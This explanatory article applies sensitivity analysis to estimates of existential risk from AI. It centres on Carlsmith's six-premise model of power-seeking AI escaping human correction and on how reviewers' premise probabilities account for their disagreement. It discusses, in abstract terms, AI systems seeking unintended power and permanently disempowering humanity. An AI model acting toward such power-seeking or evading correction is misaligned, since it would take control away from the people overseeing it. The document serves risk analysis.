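# Sensitivity analysis of AI risk estimates and the premises behind disagreement

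## Breaking an AI risk estimate into steps

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result of a calculation changes when one of its inputs changes. In estimates of AI risk, the result is the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The inputs are claims about the future, such as that AI able to plan better than people will exist by some date, or that its makers will fail to notice in time that it is working against them. People who have studied these risks for years reach estimates that differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Sensitivity analysis can trace that difference to particular inputs and check whether those inputs matter to any decision people have to make.

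### How far the estimates spread

Two computer scientists give estimates of the chance of extinction near the ends of the range. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, cites Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at above 99.99%, which is about ten thousand times as high.

Estimates also vary widely within larger groups. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and 1,321 answered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed those answers and found that they ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

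Answers depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the same question beforehand, with a median between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys, so the gap between the two medians is poor evidence about which group is right.

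Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare, since each person tends to answer a slightly different question. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Klainerman (2026) lists two more estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% for extinction, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These two numbers don't show that Williams is more worried than Irving, because they differ in both timeframe and assumptions.

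Even when two estimates cover the same event, date and conditions, the numbers alone don't show the reasoning behind them. Two people might both put the risk at 5% for different reasons. One thinks dangerous AI is nearly certain to arrive but that people will nearly always catch it in time. The other doubts that such AI will ever exist but sees almost no hope if it does. Estimates can also agree because they repeat earlier ones. When Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models, 90% of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and Kauk suspects that they were largely repeating what humans had already published, including polls.

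### Credences, conditions and chains

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Over many days, one can check whether it rains about 70% of the time when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Harford points out that setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens is of little use when the forecast is that everyone will die. A credence about extinction therefore reflects how the evidence looks to one person, and the only way to examine it is to look at the evidence and assumptions behind it.

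What goes into it is usually a set of conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the credence someone would have in B on learning that A is true. To get the probability that both happen, one multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose a town has a 50% chance of a severe storm this year, and its levee has a 20% chance of breaking if the storm comes. The chance of a storm that breaks the levee is 50% × 20% = 10%. The 20% has to be the chance of a break in a severe storm. The chance on an ordinary day is far smaller, and using it here would badly underestimate the danger.

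The same rule works for a chain of any length, provided that each new probability assumes all the earlier steps are true. An argument that reaches an overall probability this way is a decomposition, and each of its steps is a premise. Six premises at 80% each multiply to about 26%, so a person can find every premise likely and still think that they probably aren't all true.

### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks a risk estimate into premises that many people have since debated one by one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report covers one route to disaster, in which people build AI that seeks power nobody meant it to have and then lose control of it. It estimates the risk that this leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential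 (other forecasters use different definitions).

The estimate concerns what Carlsmith calls "APS" systems, meaning AI that is advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. A strategically aware system models the world accurately enough to represent what it would gain by having power over people. Each of the following premises is conditional on the ones before it.

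1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith took this from a personal forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. The missing 20% mostly covers worlds where collections of specialized tools do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek unintended power, in the situations they would actually meet, than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive enough to use: 40%.
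4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, collectively more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars: 65%. Carlsmith equates that sum with about six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities in order gives running totals of 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. The 40% on premise 5 applies only if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's overall credence in AI disempowering humanity by this route is the running total after that premise, 5.4%.

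In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't include new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell what changed. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would roughly produce the new total and would reflect more pessimism about engineering. Doubling premise 5 would have the same effect on the total, but would reflect more pessimism about how the world responds to disasters.

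Carlsmith also warns that the product is a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false. A laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might release a misaligned system that never looked attractive to use. AI that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for cases like these. The figure also excludes disasters that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI that gives the wrong people too much power, and it covers only the period before 2070. Taking premise 1 as given, which assumes that APS systems arrive by then, raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%.

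These numbers are all meant to be rough. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind. The method also has known problems. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, in which case every extra step lowers the total even if it adds no real obstacle. Using fewer steps can make the total too high by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong.

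As a check, Carlsmith rebuilt the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (35%), and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This agreement is mild reassurance at best, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers while trying to keep them consistent, and admits to being used to thinking in six steps.

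### Timelines, alignment difficulty and correction

Much of the debate over these premises falls under three broader headings. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability. Any claim about timelines needs to specify that level, because two people with "short timelines" may have quite different systems in mind. Premise 1 is a claim about timelines, with APS systems as the level and 2070 as the date.

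Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build advanced AI that does not seek power in ways its makers did not intend. Premise 3 compares this with how hard it is to build misaligned AI that people would still want to use. The premise could be false because alignment turns out to be easy, or because testing exposes misaligned systems and nobody wants to use them.

Correction means people noticing and stopping misaligned AI before the harm becomes permanent. Premise 5 is mainly a claim that correction fails. Carlsmith has in mind measures such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which might follow a frightening failure.

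Premise 4 belongs partly to alignment difficulty and partly to correction, because whether misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage depends on how hard they were to align and on how people respond to earlier, smaller failures. Premise 2, on incentives, and premise 6, on the value of what humanity would lose, fall outside all three headings.

### Three meanings of "which premise matters most"

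When someone asks which premise matters most to one person's estimate, the relevant quantity is sensitivity, which is how much the overall estimate changes when one premise's probability changes. The online tool Herrington describes calculates this for anyone who fills in its tree of possible disasters.

The same tool has a separate function for finding what accounts for the gap between two people's totals. It replaces one person's figure for a single part of the tree with the other's and shows how far the first person's total moves. Herrington calls this crux analysis, where a crux is a claim whose resolution would change someone's view of the main question. A premise can have a large effect on both people's totals but explain none of the gap if they agree about it.

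The asker may also have a decision to make and want to know which premise could change it. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a big maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but they had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped them decide what to build.

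A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Ana and Ben each estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that arrives within the next ten years.

| Premise | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerously capable AI arrives within ten years | 80% | 80% |
| It seeks power its makers did not intend, if it arrives | 50% | 5% |
| Nobody stops it in time, if it seeks such power | 10% | 10% |
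| Overall | 4% | 0.4% |

Ana's total is most sensitive to the last premise, correction. Raising that premise by ten percentage points would double her total to 8%, while the same increase would bring it only to 4.5% if applied to arrival, or 4.8% if applied to power-seeking. But Ana and Ben both give correction 10%, so it doesn't explain why her total is ten times his. That gap comes entirely from the premise about power-seeking.

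Suppose Ana and Ben share a grant that can fund either a quick safety project or a slow one. The quick project would be ready in time no matter when the AI arrives. The slow one would cut the risk three times as much, but it takes ten years and is worthless if the AI arrives first. Assume that the AI does arrive eventually and is equally dangerous whatever the date. Both put the chance of arrival within ten years at 80%, so the slow project has a 20% chance of being ready in time. That makes it worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times as much as the quick one, and they should fund the quick one. The slow project would be the better choice if the chance of arrival within ten years fell below two-thirds. New evidence about power-seeking or correction would change the value of both projects in the same proportion, so it would not affect the choice. The arrival date is therefore the only thing worth investigating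 before they spend the money, even though Ana and Ben agree on it and it affects Ana's total least.

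## How much one premise moves the overall estimate

Ana's total was most sensitive to the correction premise because it was the least likely of her three. An estimate made by multiplying any number of probabilities is likewise most sensitive to the smallest one.

### Points, proportions and headroom

Call the overall estimate P and the premises p₁ to pₙ:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Now change one premise, pᵢ, and hold the others fixed. The others multiply to P/pᵢ, so whatever someone adds to pᵢ, the total grows by P/pᵢ times that amount. In calculus this rate of change is the derivative:

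∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ

A one-percentage-point change moves the overall estimate most when it is made to the least likely premise, because the effect is proportional to the overall estimate divided by that premise's probability. The table shows the effect for each of Carlsmith's six premises, whose probabilities multiply to 5.1%.

| Premise | Probability | Effect of one more percentage point on the total | Total if the premise were certain |
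|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | +0.079 points | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | +0.064 points | 6.4% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | +0.128 points | 12.8% |
| 4. Misaligned ones do $1 trillion of damage | 65% | +0.079 points | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | +0.128 points | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | +0.054 points | 5.4% |

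A point added to premise 3 or premise 5 therefore raises the overall estimate more than twice as much as a point added to premise 6. But a point is a bigger change in belief when someone is already close to certain. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of their remaining doubt, while going from 40% to 41% removes a sixtieth.

Under proportional changes, by contrast, all the premises matter equally, because multiplying any one probability by 1.1 multiplies the total by 1.1. Raising premise 1 from 65% to 71.5% takes the total from 5.1% to 5.7%, and so does raising premise 5 from 40% to 44%. The exception is premise 6, which is already at 95% and cannot rise by a tenth.

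A premise's headroom is how far its probability can rise before it reaches 100%. Raising premise i to 100% multiplies the total by 1/pᵢ, which is the most that premise can increase it on its own. For premise 6, that adds only about 5% to the total in relative terms, while for premise 3 or premise 5 it multiplies the total by 2.5. The last two columns of the table contain the same digits because P/pᵢ is both the derivative and the total when pᵢ reaches 100%. Any of the six premises, including premise 6, can still bring the total close to zero if it is nearly certain to be false.

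Rejecting one premise is enough to make the risk negligible, but reaching 40% requires raising at least three, because even with premises 3 and 5 both at 100% the total is only 32%. Carlsmith later revised his estimate to more than 10%. If he changed only one premise, it must have been 3 or 5, because no other premise could have raised the total that far on its own.

### One-at-a-time tests

A common way to present sensitivity is to vary the premises one at a time. The analyst starts with a best guess for every premise, sets one premise to a low value and then a high value, and records the overall estimate each time. The analyst then returns that premise to its best guess and does the same with the next. On a chart, each premise gets a horizontal bar running from the lower overall estimate to the higher one. The bars are sorted from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, and the tapering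 shape is why people call the chart a tornado diagram.

The width of a bar is the derivative times the width of the range:

(P/pᵢ) × (high value − low value)

The ranking therefore depends on the ranges as well as on the premises. If an analyst moves each of Carlsmith's premises ten percentage points either way, one at a time, premises 3 and 5 tie for the largest effect, with the overall estimate running from 3.9% to 6.4%. If the analyst instead moves each premise up or down by 5% of its own value, all six premises tie, each moving the estimate between 4.9% and 5.4%.

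An analyst could also set each premise's range by how uncertain they are about it. Suppose they are fairly settled on alignment difficulty, at 35% to 45%, but have little idea when APS systems will arrive and allow anything from 30% to 95%. The bar for timelines then runs from 2.4% to 7.5%, and the bar for alignment difficulty from 4.5% to 5.8%. The timelines bar is longer because its range is so much wider, even though a one-point change in premise 1 still moves the total less than a one-point change in premise 3.

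A tornado diagram is hard to interpret unless its ranges are printed beside it. A premise can get a long bar because the total responds strongly to it or because the analyst knows little about it. Herrington's online tool distinguishes these two causes. Its sensitivity display uses only the derivative of the total with respect to each premise. Users who also enter ranges can open a second display, which shows how much the uncertainty in the total would shrink if they became surer of each value.

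The bars also can't be added together to find the effect of changing several premises. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 to 50% adds 1.3 points to the total, but raising both adds 2.9. For the same reason, no bar on a six-premise chart can reach the 40% that Carlsmith got by setting every premise to its high-end value at once. That test shows how high the total can go, but not which premises raise it most.

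### Linear, log and log-odds scales

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The base-10 logarithms of the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises are −0.187, −0.097, −0.398, −0.187, −0.398 and −0.022, which add up to −1.289, the logarithm of 5.1%. Certainty has a logarithm of zero, so each term shows how much one premise contributes to lowering the estimate from 100%. Premises 3 and 5 together account for 62% of the logarithmic total, and premise 6 accounts for less than 2%. The main reason to use logarithms is that they split the total by premise, which also lets us divide up the gap between two people's estimates.

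Logarithms also change which gaps look large. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, put his own figures into Carlsmith's three-premise version. He multiplied 85%, 95% and 95% to get a 77% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The sceptics' final median was a 0.12% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Yet one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

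| Pair of estimates | Linear scale: difference | Log scale: ratio of probabilities | Log-odds scale: ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 77% | 72 points | 15 | 64 |
| 0.12% and 1% | 0.88 points | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 1% and 5% | 4 points | 5 | 5.2 |
| 95% and 99% | 4 points | 1.04 | 5.2 |

The gap between 5% and 77% is about 80 times the gap between 0.12% and 1% on the linear scale, but only about 1.3 times as large on the log scale, where distance is the logarithm of the ratio. The choice of scale also affects how changes of mind compare. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median changed 250 times as much in percentage points, but both medians changed by about a fifth of their starting value.

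A log scale puts 95% and 99% at almost the same point, but log-odds separate them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. Their base-10 logarithms are −1.28 and +1.28, the same distance either side of an even chance. This symmetry fits one commenter's objection to Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A 5% risk means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too high.

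Percentage points are the natural unit for expected harm, since cutting a risk from 5% to 4% prevents ten times as much expected harm as cutting it from 0.5% to 0.4%. Logarithms are best for splitting a product into one term per premise. Log-odds are best for tracking evidence, because by Bayes' theorem a given piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, provided they agree on how strong it is. Evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move one person from 5% to 21% and another from 0.12% to 0.6%, which are equal steps in log-odds. The log-odds of a product don't split into one term per premise, but this hardly matters when the total is small, because the odds are then almost equal to the probability.

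Even on a logarithmic measure, a question can score much lower for someone with a low estimate of risk than for someone with a high one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) score forecasting questions by how much the answers would be expected to shift a person's estimate of extinction risk. They measure the shift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure of how different two probability distributions are. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million sees only a one-in-a-million chance of learning that it will happen, so even the best possible question gets a tiny score. To compare people, the researchers divide each score by the highest score possible given that person's estimate.

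Which premise matters most can depend on the scale. A reader of Carlsmith's figures might think premise 3, on alignment difficulty, could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and premise 5, on correction failing, anywhere from 4% to 40%. Premise 3 could then raise the total from 5.1% to 12.8%, a change of 7.7 points, while premise 5 could lower it from 5.1% to 0.5%, a change of 4.6 points. Premise 3 matters more in percentage points, but premise 5 matters more on the log scale, because it could divide the total by ten while premise 3 could only multiply it by 2.5. Log-odds give the same ranking as the log scale.

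For high estimates, the larger of two changes can be different in log-odds than in percentage points or ratios. Setting Soares's timelines premise to 100% would raise his total from 77% to 90%. Cutting his last premise, that misaligned systems cause a catastrophe once people deploy them, from 95% to 75% would lower the total to 61%. The second change is larger in points (16 against 14) and as a ratio (1.27 against 1.18). The first is larger in log-odds because it cuts the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by more than half, from 23% to 10%.

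### Several routes to catastrophe

Everything so far assumes a single chain in which every premise has to be true. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this a conjunctive model and contrasts it with a disjunctive one, in which any of several conditions is enough. The total probability can't be higher than that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, or lower than that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one.

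Adding even one small route to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's six-step chain reduces the proportional effect of each premise on the total. If such routes add two percentage points, the top of his range, the total is about 7.1%, and lowering a premise in the main chain can't bring it below 2%. A 10% rise in one of those premises now raises the total by only 7%, because the main chain supplies 72% of the risk. The logarithm of the total is also no longer a sum of one term per premise.

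Herrington's tree has many routes, and at each fork it divides possible futures into two groups. If a is the probability of one group, and x and y are the chances of catastrophe in the two groups, the total is

P = a × x + (1 − a) × y

The derivative with respect to x is a, but the derivative with respect to a is x − y, which can be negative or zero. Suppose there is a 60% chance (a) that most of the danger comes from a single AI, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does (x), and a 15% chance if the danger comes from many AIs (y). The total is 12%, and each percentage point added to the 60% lowers it by 0.05 points. One commenter on the tool complained that a fork about whether the AI has a model of the danger it is causing seemed irrelevant to the risk. Anyone who agrees can enter the same chance of catastrophe on both sides, which makes the estimate's sensitivity to that fork zero.

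Soares goes further and argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long chain of conditions. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and the research culture takes alignment seriously and competently (60%). The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, so the risk is 77.5%. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but they show how the lopsidedness reverses. Catastrophe is now certain if any one condition fails, while guaranteeing any one condition still leaves the risk high. Guaranteeing the 20 years, for example, would only lower it to 55%.

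Carlsmith replied that the argument depends mostly on whether survival requires all three conditions, which he thinks is clearly less than 100% likely. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a less competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. His objection is good because a chain of survival conditions misses some ways to survive, and a chain of catastrophe conditions has the same problem with ways to fail. It doesn't change the arithmetic, but an analyst needs a reason to think the premises are necessary before relying on the rule that any one of them can remove the risk.

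### Splitting and merging premises

Both the total and the ranking also depend on where authors divide one premise from the next. Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He tested himself by quickly putting numbers on all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69% instead of 77%.

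Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, noticed a proportionally larger effect. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that his premises multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. If that means 2%, the product was a fifth of what he would have predicted. Soares's drop is larger in percentage points, but it is only a factor of about 1.1. Two people's rough checks are too few to establish how large the effect usually is. Another commenter on the same page noted that leaving a step out amounts to giving it 100%, so a figure of 100% should be no more controversial than an omission.

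Carlsmith argues that some claims have many parts and deserve a low probability for that reason, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also thinks that three premises are close to the minimum for the AI risk argument: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

Splitting premises changes which one looks most important, even if it leaves the total unchanged. In Carlsmith's six-premise version, alignment difficulty and the failure of correction tie as the most important. In his three-premise version, the last premise (that misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe) gets 20% and alignment difficulty gets 35%. Adding one point to the last premise raises the total by 0.23 points, against 0.13 for alignment difficulty. Raising the last premise to 100% would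 multiply the total by five, against about three for alignment difficulty. The last premise has a low probability because it combines several obstacles into one step, not because Carlsmith changed his mind about correction.

Logarithms help somewhat, because the logarithm of a merged premise's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its parts. Premises 4 and 5 merge into a single premise at 26%, whose logarithm of −0.585 is the sum of −0.187 and −0.398. An analyst can therefore add up the logarithms for correction, however finely an author has divided it, and compare the total with alignment difficulty, but must still decide what belongs under each heading.

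### Premises that move together

A one-at-a-time test changes one premise and keeps the later ones fixed, but the reason for the change often affects those too. Suppose someone raises premise 1 from 65% to 90% after concluding that AI is progressing faster than expected. That change alone raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.1%. But faster progress also leaves less time to solve alignment and to react to accidents. If premises 3 and 5 each rise from 40% to 50% as a result, the total rises to 11.1%, an increase three times as large as the one from premise 1 alone.

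Soares's estimate has this kind of link, because he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) arrived after 2070. The date therefore affects more than the first premise.

Raising the probability of one premise can also require lowering that of another. Premise 4 requires $1 trillion of damage, but Carlsmith could have chosen $100 billion. More futures would meet that lower threshold, so premise 4 might rise to 80%. Many of the added futures would be milder ones from which people recover. Premise 5 would therefore have to fall to 32.5%, because the chance that humanity loses power doesn't depend on the threshold. Raising premise 4 alone would instead increase the estimated risk by 23%.

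Where the line falls also matters to Soares because he expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. That would make premise 5 very likely if premise 4 is true. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to tie it more closely to premise 4.

Like this report, published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The remedies it reviews include Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events that specify how the probability of each event depends on others.

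Carlsmith suggests the simpler fix of making a shared cause a separate premise. His candidates include a very fast rise in AI capabilities and general incompetence in society's response. He doubts that all the premises share such a cause, since the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well people respond.

Incompetence could affect two premises at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that governments and companies handle early failures badly. If they do, premise 4 gets 80% and premise 5 gets 60%. If they handle them well, premise 4 gets 50% and premise 5 gets 8%. Premise 4 still averages Carlsmith's 65%, premise 5 still averages his 40% across the cases where premise 4 holds, and the total is still 5.1%. But finding out which case is real would move the total to either 9.5% or 0.8%. A tornado diagram of the original six premises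 would not show this twelvefold difference, because it has no bar for incompetence.

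## Dividing the gap between high and low estimates among the premises

When any two people put probabilities on the same list of premises, logarithms can split the gap between their estimates into one part per premise, just as they split a single estimate.

### Splitting the gap between two people

Suppose one person's premises a₁ to aₙ multiply to A, and another person's premises b₁ to bₙ multiply to B. Then

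log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(aₙ/bₙ)

The left-hand side is the log gap. Each premise's share of the gap is its term divided by the log gap. The shares add up to 100% and don't depend on the base of the logarithm.

Carlsmith's premises multiply to 5.1% and Ben Garfinkel's to 0.4%, so Carlsmith's total is 12.7 times as high.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Ratio | Base-10 log of ratio | Share of gap |
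|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 0.34 | 30% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 2.67 | 0.43 | 39% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 1.30 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 0.10 | 9% |
| Total | 5.1% | 0.4% | 12.7 | 1.10 | 100% |

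Alignment difficulty and timelines together make up more than two-thirds of the gap. Garfinkel took a similar view in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, writing that premise 3 seemed to be the most important point of disagreement.

He also found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or political unrest, and some of these would be much more alarming signs than others. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. The two premises are easy to merge afterwards when the gap is measured in logs. Their combined probability is 26% for Carlsmith and 15% for Garfinkel, and they account for 22% of the log gap, the sum of their separate shares before rounding. How that 22% divides between them matters little, because it depends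 on where Carlsmith happened to draw the trillion-dollar line.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in another copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, reached nearly the same total as Garfinkel with a different set of estimates. His six figures were 25%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. Three of them, including the one for alignment difficulty, match Carlsmith's, so those premises contribute nothing to the gap between Aschenbrenner's total and Carlsmith's. Timelines account for 42% of the gap, permanent disempowerment for 30%, and the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, for 28%. Aschenbrenner thought that AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, and might have better values than humans.

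The same evidence would change Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's estimates by very different amounts. Evidence that persuaded Garfinkel to accept Carlsmith's 40% on alignment difficulty would raise his total from 0.4% to 1.1%, but it would give Aschenbrenner no reason to change his, because he already accepted that figure. Evidence that persuaded both of them to accept Carlsmith's 65% on timelines would bring Garfinkel's total to 0.9% and Aschenbrenner's to 1.4%.

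To find this difference, it is better to compare Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's premises directly than to divide the gap between their totals, because the totals are so close. Aschenbrenner's is only 1.28 times Garfinkel's, since disagreements in opposite directions nearly cancel. Dividing the gap, even with correct arithmetic, gives alignment difficulty a share of 392% and three other premises negative shares.

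Gaps above Carlsmith's estimate look different from gaps below it. The premises of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, multiply to 44%, or 8.5 times Carlsmith's total. Permanent disempowerment accounts for 40% of that gap, alignment difficulty for 29% and timelines for 8%. Timelines could not contribute much because Carlsmith's estimate for that premise was already 65%, which can rise by a factor of only 1.5 before reaching 100%. Kokotajlo's direct estimate of the overall risk was higher than his product, at 65%. The method divides up only the product of someone's premises, so it doesn't assign the difference between 44% and 65% to any premise.

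On the three-premise version, Carlsmith gives 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for the last premise, that misaligned systems go on to cause an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%. Timelines account for 9% of the gap between them, alignment difficulty for 35%, and the last premise for 55%. Although Soares is best known for thinking alignment is very hard, more than half of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems.

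### Splitting the spread across a group

With more than two people there is no single gap to divide, but there is a spread of totals. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean, and covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The variance of log P is the covariance of log P with itself. Because log P is the sum of the premises' logarithms, that covariance splits into one term per premise:

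Var(log P) = Cov(log p₁, log P) + … + Cov(log pₙ, log P)

Dividing by the left-hand side gives each premise's share:

share of premise i = Cov(log pᵢ, log P) / Var(log P)

The shares add up to one. For a group of two, they equal the shares of the log gap. A premise gets a large share if people's answers to it vary a lot and the people who give it low probabilities also have low totals. Its share is negative if those people tend to have high totals.

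*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* tabulates figures from twelve reviewers, with Carlsmith's own for reference. The calculation covers Carlsmith and nine of the reviewers, because the figures for the other three are incomplete. The table has only the three-premise figures for Soares. David Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, and an anonymous computer scientist gave none for alignment difficulty and only upper or lower bounds for several others. The shares below come from the products of the premise probabilities, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

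| Premise | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Thorstad and Garfinkel | Without Thorstad and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 1% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| 2. Incentives | 9% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 47% | 25% | 13% | 29% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 6% | 17% | 24% | 27% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 36% | 25% | 26% | 19% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0% | 11% | 14% | 7% |

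One reviewer, David Thorstad, is the main reason that alignment difficulty seems to explain almost half of the disagreement among all ten people, and timelines almost none of it. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 0.5%, for a total of about two in ten million. The next-lowest total, Garfinkel's, is some 18,000 times as high. Thorstad's distance from the mean accounts for 78% of the variance. Splitting the gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad alone gives alignment difficulty a share of 48% and disempowerment 35%, which is close to the first column.

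Thorstad's figures still deserve consideration. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) later argued against the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power, and someone who finds that argument persuasive should give premise 3 a low probability. But a logarithmic measure gives the choice between 0.1% and 1% as much weight as the choice between 10% and 100%, even though few people can say why they chose 0.1% over 1%.

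Thorstad's estimates also hide the effect of timelines. Among the other nine people, those with low totals tend to expect long timelines. Thorstad had by far the lowest total but gave the timelines premise 75%, which is higher than most, and including these estimates is enough to cancel the pattern.

Removing Thorstad leaves alignment difficulty and permanent disempowerment tied at 25% of the gap, and which one ranks higher then depends on who else is included. Also removing Garfinkel, whose 15% is the lowest remaining figure for alignment difficulty, halves that premise's share and drops it to fifth place. Removing Aschenbrenner instead, whose 20% is the lowest remaining figure for disempowerment, puts alignment difficulty first. The ranking of individual premises is too fragile to support any claim about which one most divides people who have studied the argument.

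Two results are more robust. Incentives explain little once Thorstad is excluded, and premises 4 and 5 together account for 42% to 51% of the variance in every column, more than any other premise except alignment difficulty in the first column. Merging them is fair for the reason Garfinkel gave, but their combined share isn't purely about correction, because premise 4 belongs partly to alignment difficulty.

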